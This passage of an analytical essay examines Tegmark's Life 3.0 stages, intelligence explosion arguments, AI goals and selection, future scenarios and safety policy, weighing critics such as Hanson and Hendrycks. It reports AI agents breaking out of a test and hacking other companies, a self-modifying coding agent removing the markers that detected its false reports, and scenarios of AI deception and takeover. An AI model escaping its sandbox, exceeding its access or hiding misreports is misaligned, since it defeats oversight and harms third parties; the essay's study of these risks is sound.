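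But people at Google were designing AI chips a decade ago, with little help from AI, and that did not make Google Life 3.0. The people in an AI laboratory still have the bodies that evolution gave them, and they make the most important decisions. The laboratory is probably best described as Life 2.1 with unusually capable tools. It would come much closer to Life 3.0 if the models chose the research problems and directed the chip projects themselves.

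| Criterion | Evidence in late 2026 | A single model | A laboratory of people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retains its complexity | People provide power and repairs | Only with help | Yes |
| Replicates | Weights copy exactly, but each running copy needs chips | Yes, usually with help | Loosely, when staff found new laboratories |
| Designs its software | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI unaided; people set priorities | Only in small ways, such as notes and scripts | Yes |
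| Designs its hardware | Models improved circuits in Jalapeño; an agent designed a simple processor | No, it contributes parts of chips for later models | Partly: its chips, but not its people's bodies |
| Manufactures its hardware (not required for Life 3.0) | People build and run the factories | No | No, it relies on suppliers |
| Stage | | Not Life 3.0; the scheme has no stage for things that others design | About 2.1 |

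## How to reason from the stages to AI risk and AI futures

The three stages sort life by how far it can design itself. They leave open what would happen if Life 3.0 arrived. To get from the stages to a warning about AI, Tegmark needs a longer argument, which we can set out in five steps:

1. Life that designs itself adapts faster than life that has to wait for evolution.
2. Intelligence is substrate independent, so machines can have it too.
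3. An AI that can design AI could start an intelligence explosion.
4. The outcome then depends on the AI's goals.
5. Safety work has to come before superintelligence, because a single accident could be irreversible.

Only the first step comes directly from the stages. The others add assumptions about computers, AI research, goals and accidents, any of which a reader could reject while accepting the classification.

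### Adapting faster, with or without a body

The peanut allergy and the resistant bacteria support the first step for software. For hardware, Tegmark said in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, that people can't make their brains ten times bigger at the press of a button, while a company that wants more computing power can fill a building the size of an aircraft hangar with machines.

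Hardware still changes much more slowly than software. A company can copy a new program in seconds, but a new chip has to be made in a factory, and OpenAI took nine months to get the Jalapeño design ready for one. Faster adaptation also matters for risk only if it brings power over others. Tegmark thinks it did for humans, who came to dominate the Earth, though bacteria are still everywhere.

His case for the second step relies on Alan Turing's result that any computer that can carry out a certain minimum set of operations can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Tegmark concludes that computation is substrate independent, and that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". In New Left Review, Impett accepted Turing's result but objected that it has nothing to do with bodies. It shows that a machine can run any program another computer can run, but not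 that the machine can acquire the program. Many AI researchers, Impett wrote, would question whether a machine could learn about our world from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching it.

Impett was right about the logic, but his doubt matters less now. Language models learned mostly from text, and they now prove new theorems and write much of the software in AI laboratories. A machine doesn't need hands to design AI software, but it would need robotic hands or willing people to build factories and replace broken chips.

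### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would set off recursive self-improvement. Tegmark puts the critical point earlier, when machines can design AI, even if they are still bad at other things.

He opens his book with a story about this, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team works in secret inside a large company on an AI called Prometheus, which is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. They launch it at nine on a Friday morning, on computers with no internet connection. By ten it has redesigned itself once, and at two in the afternoon version 5.0 far exceeds their benchmarks. That night they put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online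 for pay, and it earns more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on computing.

By Sunday night Prometheus has made an animated film that brings some of the Omegas to tears. After three months their media company takes in over $100 million a day. Within two years, engineers following Prometheus's instructions have built computer hardware much better than any before it, and the Omegas' news channels are starting to steer public opinion. Eventually an alliance that the Omegas control takes on the role of a world government.

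In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a 2017 review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Tegmark's book is supposedly about life that redesigns its hardware but contains little about hardware. He argued that its core is a scenario in which AI quickly redesigns its own software, which people in the field sometimes call "foom".

The story mostly supports him. Prometheus does improve its hardware, but only after it has far surpassed its makers on ordinary chips. On that first Friday it redesigns only its software, so by Tegmark's definitions it is not yet Life 3.0, although the intelligence explosion is well under way. The danger in the story therefore starts before Prometheus becomes Life 3.0, and an AI could become very powerful without ever reaching that stage.

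Hanson's main objection was to the speed. He thought the story required a simple, undiscovered design that makes a computer generally clever first and then lets it learn any particular job with little data or hardware. People don't learn that way; students mostly pick up specific skills and are bad at applying them elsewhere. Tegmark suspects that simpler designs than the brain exist, because evolution had to produce something that assembles and repairs itself and uses little energy. Hanson saw no reason to give this suspicion much weight. Technology has usually improved gradually, with the leading team only a little ahead. Even after humans could talk and copy each other, they needed roughly a million years to take over.

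The explosion depends on whether successive redesigns get faster. Suppose each redesign brings the same percentage gain, the first takes an hour, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time, 1 + ½ + ¼ + … hours, stays under two hours however many redesigns there are, so only physical limits would stop the process. If every redesign instead takes an hour, growth is steady and exponential. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the AI's ability to find them, progress slows.

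METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is far slower than the four redesigns in five hours in Tegmark's story. The estimate shows that AI speeds up AI research, but not which of these patterns will follow. Anthropic also has close competitors, while the Omegas have none.

Tegmark does not present the story as a forecast. In passages that Hanson quotes, he says there is "a major controversy" about both main features of the story, a takeoff within days and a single winner, and he recommends humility about what anyone can know. Tegmark (2017) also discusses slower takeoffs and "multipolar" outcomes, in which several powers coexist. He grants that other companies could catch up if takeoff lasted decades. But he doubts that a balance between superintelligences would last, because better transport and communication have let people coordinate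 over ever larger distances, and because rivals who each control a superintelligence might be tempted to strike first.

Hanson replied that a slow trend towards wider coordination hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world. This seems right. Humility is a good reason to rule out neither a fast takeoff nor a lasting balance of power. Even if Tegmark is wrong on this point, he can keep his warning, because several powerful AIs with bad goals could do as much damage as one.

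### Goals and agency

AI could harm people without wishing to, if its goals are incompatible with theirs. In an October 2026 interview with the physicist Brian Keating, Tegmark compared this to how people treat ants, which they don't hate but destroy when they get in the way. *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports one of his examples, in which robots decide to cover California with data centres. When residents try to stop them from demolishing houses, the robots treat the resistance as an obstacle and justify what they do next as self-defence.

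Good goals might not last either. In the book, Tegmark points out that people don't always keep their childhood goals as they grow more intelligent, and that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving AI that is certain to keep its own. The Omegas keep Prometheus off the internet for this reason.

Hossaini thinks this focus on superintelligence misses a nearer threat. He argues that intelligence does not by itself make a system want anything, and that agency matters instead. He defines agency as the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. People have observed it only in living things, which have it because they must find energy and maintain themselves. Bacteria and slime moulds had it long before evolution produced much intelligence.

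Hossaini worries more about stupid machines that seek energy and reproduce. He describes a crude robot from 1998 that used a simple neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects. He writes that if such a machine could make its own replacements, it could cause widespread harm, as zebra mussels and other invasive species do. He proposes engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits to look for digital agents that may have emerged unnoticed on the internet.

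He is right that intelligence alone is not a motive, but a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that an agent spent four and a half days on its task before working out that hacking was the best way to complete it. In Hossaini's terms this was mechanical agency, because the task came from outside. His limits on collecting energy would not have prevented the hacking.

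An AI could also pay for its electricity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned of "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. These agents would have most of the abilities Hossaini fears, but they would probably also need to be quite intelligent, so the two threats may be less separate than he suggests.

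### Does Life 3.0 escape evolution?

In Scientific American, Tegmark describes Life 3.0 as "finally fully free from its evolutionary shackles". If so, its designers would determine its goals, but if selection still acts on Life 3.0, it might come to have goals that no designer wanted.

Tegmark similarly argues that people's feelings now have more authority than their genes, since people can use birth control and ignore the genes' "goal" of replication. Hanson replied that evolution will continue, and in the long run it can weed out those who rebel most against genetic priorities. He was writing about humans, but his reasoning does not depend on genes. Selection requires variation, inheritance, and variants that differ in how many copies they leave. AI systems that made altered copies of themselves could meet all three conditions.

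Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, applied this reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that competition will push companies and armies to adopt AIs that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, even if nobody likes the overall result. AIs that look after their own interests would then tend to outlast those that put humans first.

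The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered him in *The Selfish Machine?*, which compares AI development to domestication. Breeders can select animals for docility, and developers can select AIs for obedience, so selection does not have to produce selfishness. But they agreed that AIs which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be very dangerous. Which comparison fits better probably depends on what buyers can observe. A customer can easily see whether an AI finishes its work but may not notice how.

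One experiment shows this problem on a small scale. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version, archives those that work and builds further versions from some of them. Its score on a test of repairing real software rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it never changed. When the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely reporting that it had used its tools, one version got a high score by removing the markers they used to detect the false reports.

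A system can design its own changes and still be subject to selection. Selection would end only if its copies never differed, or if a single power controlled all copying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that a single power at the top might be the only way to keep evolution from eliminating much of what we value. Tegmark's claim that Life 3.0 is free from evolution is therefore most plausible in a world controlled by a single power, but his arguments for that outcome are among his weakest.

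### Who would be in control?

The book describes twelve possible futures, none of which Tegmark treats as inevitable. Conn (2017) summarised them for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. The table groups them by who is in control. "Uploads" are human minds that run on computers.

| In control | Futures |
|---|---|
| AI, with people still alive | **Benevolent dictator:** AI openly runs society by strict rules. **Protector god:** AI helps people but hides its influence. **Zookeeper:** AI keeps some people, who are miserable. **Gatekeeper:** AI interferes only to prevent another superintelligence. |
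| AI, with people gone | **Conquerors:** AI gets rid of us. **Descendants:** AI replaces us but gives us a graceful exit. |
| People | **Enslaved god:** people confine a superintelligence and use it. **1984:** a surveillance state bans the research. **Reversion:** people return to a pre-technological society. **Egalitarian utopia:** people, cyborgs and uploads live without private property. |
| People and AIs together | **Libertarian utopia:** property rights keep the peace. |
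| Nobody | **Self-destruction:** people wipe themselves out first. |

Similar futures still come up in public debate. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned that AI could turn humanity into a protected curiosity. A month later, Elon Musk came close to endorsing the "descendants" scenario. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software, and suggests that humanity could succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

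Tegmark thinks the "descendants" and "conquerors" scenarios are remarkably similar, because humans disappear in both and the only difference is how the last generations are treated. Parents can be proud of a child who is smarter than they are and achieves things they won't live to see. But an AI could pretend to share our values until humans were gone. Tegmark asks whether any guarantee about its later behaviour could make people feel good about being replaced.

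Hanson made fun of this worry, writing that his own children had never assured him they weren't just pretending to share his values, and that he would now demand rigorous proof of their loyalty. He has a point, since every generation hands the world to successors whose values it can't control. But children have the same kind of brain as their parents and grow up among other people, and billions of earlier children have shown how such people usually turn out. Nobody has comparable evidence about a superintelligence. Hanson's reply is a good argument against demanding a guarantee, but not against asking for better evidence than friendly behaviour.

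John Wyatt, a doctor and Christian ethicist, objected in his review, *Life 3.0*, that Tegmark treats software as the most precious part of life and hardware as disposable. He called this "a modern physicist's version of ancient Platonism", in which bodies are inferior and what matters is immaterial. On this view, humanity is a temporary stage on the way to non-biological life.

Whether the "descendants" future looks like a success or a disaster depends on whether one cares more that knowledge and intelligence continue or that particular people, with bodies and families, go on living. The three stages don't settle which view is right, because the ability to redesign oneself is not a measure of worth. Tegmark invites Wyatt's reading when he calls Life 3.0 a "final upgrade" that would let the universe "fulfill its potential". But Tegmark also cares about people. Wyatt himself reports that Tegmark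 cried after a robotics exhibition in London at the thought that humans might be making themselves obsolete.

### Does safety work have to come first?

People have usually made technology safer by learning from mistakes. They discovered fire, had accidents, and later invented fire extinguishers and fire departments. Tegmark argues that this approach fails once a single accident can outweigh all of a technology's benefits, as an accidental nuclear war might. He points out that society spends more on the safety of nuclear reactors than on the safety of mousetraps. If a superintelligence with the wrong goals took control, people might never get a chance to correct the mistake.

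Hanson doubted that technology in general is moving in this direction, and he thought nuclear power was a bad example because excessive regulation had arguably killed it. He also pointed out that Tegmark wants rigorous answers to questions about ethics and the meaning of life before anyone builds a superintelligence. Philosophers have worked on these questions for more than two thousand years, so taken literally, this would amount to an indefinite ban.

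By 2026 Tegmark was asking for more practical measures. He told Democracy Now! that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug companies do, and that nobody should be allowed to carry out recursive self-improvement. His institute has also called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. He defended it in *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira moderated before Ball joined OpenAI. American officials object that China would not pause. Tegmark answers that the Chinese government likes being in control and would not let a company build something that could overthrow it.

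A serious chance of an irreversible accident would justify these measures even if takeoff took years rather than a weekend. The breakout at OpenAI did relatively little damage, and the company paused parts of its frontier development afterwards, so learning from mistakes still works for some AI accidents. Tegmark and Hanson disagree about whether it would work for a much more capable agent, and one small accident can't settle that question.

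### Is AI a new species?

In the interview with Keating, Tegmark said that we should see superintelligent AI as a new species and not just as a tool. According to InternetUA, he reasons that a species is something that can retain its complexity and copy itself, and that AI can obviously make copies. He expects robots eventually to clear land, build factories and produce more robots. He asks whether people would still be in charge of the Earth, and if not, why they should agree to that.

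Those two criteria are Tegmark's 2017 definition of life, whereas biologists usually use "species" to mean a kind of organism, often a population whose members can interbreed. A single bacterium meets his criteria but is not a species. His argument would be clearer if he said that AI could become a new form of life, though the objections about power and repairs would still apply.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejects the comparison. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he disagreed with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had spoken of a new digital species. "These are still tools," Etzioni said, though he allowed that they are power tools. When he debated Tegmark in October 2026, they disagreed about whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error (Etzioni, 2026, *Etzioni on AI*). They agreed that companies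 can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

The breakout could have involved both. People chose the task and failed to secure the test, and the agent found a way out that they had not intended. Calling AI a "tool" draws attention to the people responsible, which helps in deciding whom to regulate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* uses the word this way, for something we can and should keep under control. But ordinary tools don't look for ways around restrictions, so "agent" describes that behaviour better. Tegmark's example of the data centres in California requires only an agent in this sense.

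The word "species" adds the ideas of copying and inheritance. If an AI can copy itself without help, switching off one copy does not end the problem, the number of copies can grow quickly, and selection can begin to act on them. These differences matter mainly for something like Ball's self-sovereign agents, and much less for a model that runs only when a company decides to run it.

The word "species" also suggests things Tegmark has not shown. He told Democracy Now! that the smarter species tends to dominate, which is why humans are not the ones in cages at the zoo. This treats AIs as a group with a common interest opposed to ours. Yet when he described the agents in the Hugging Face incident to Keating, he said they cooperated but also suspected one another of cheating and got into conflicts. Species also don't always compete for dominance. In the Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?*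 (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes a symbiosis with AI in which human thinking finds a new role, much as mitochondria did inside larger cells. Biology has plenty of examples of both domination and symbiosis, so neither outcome is guaranteed.
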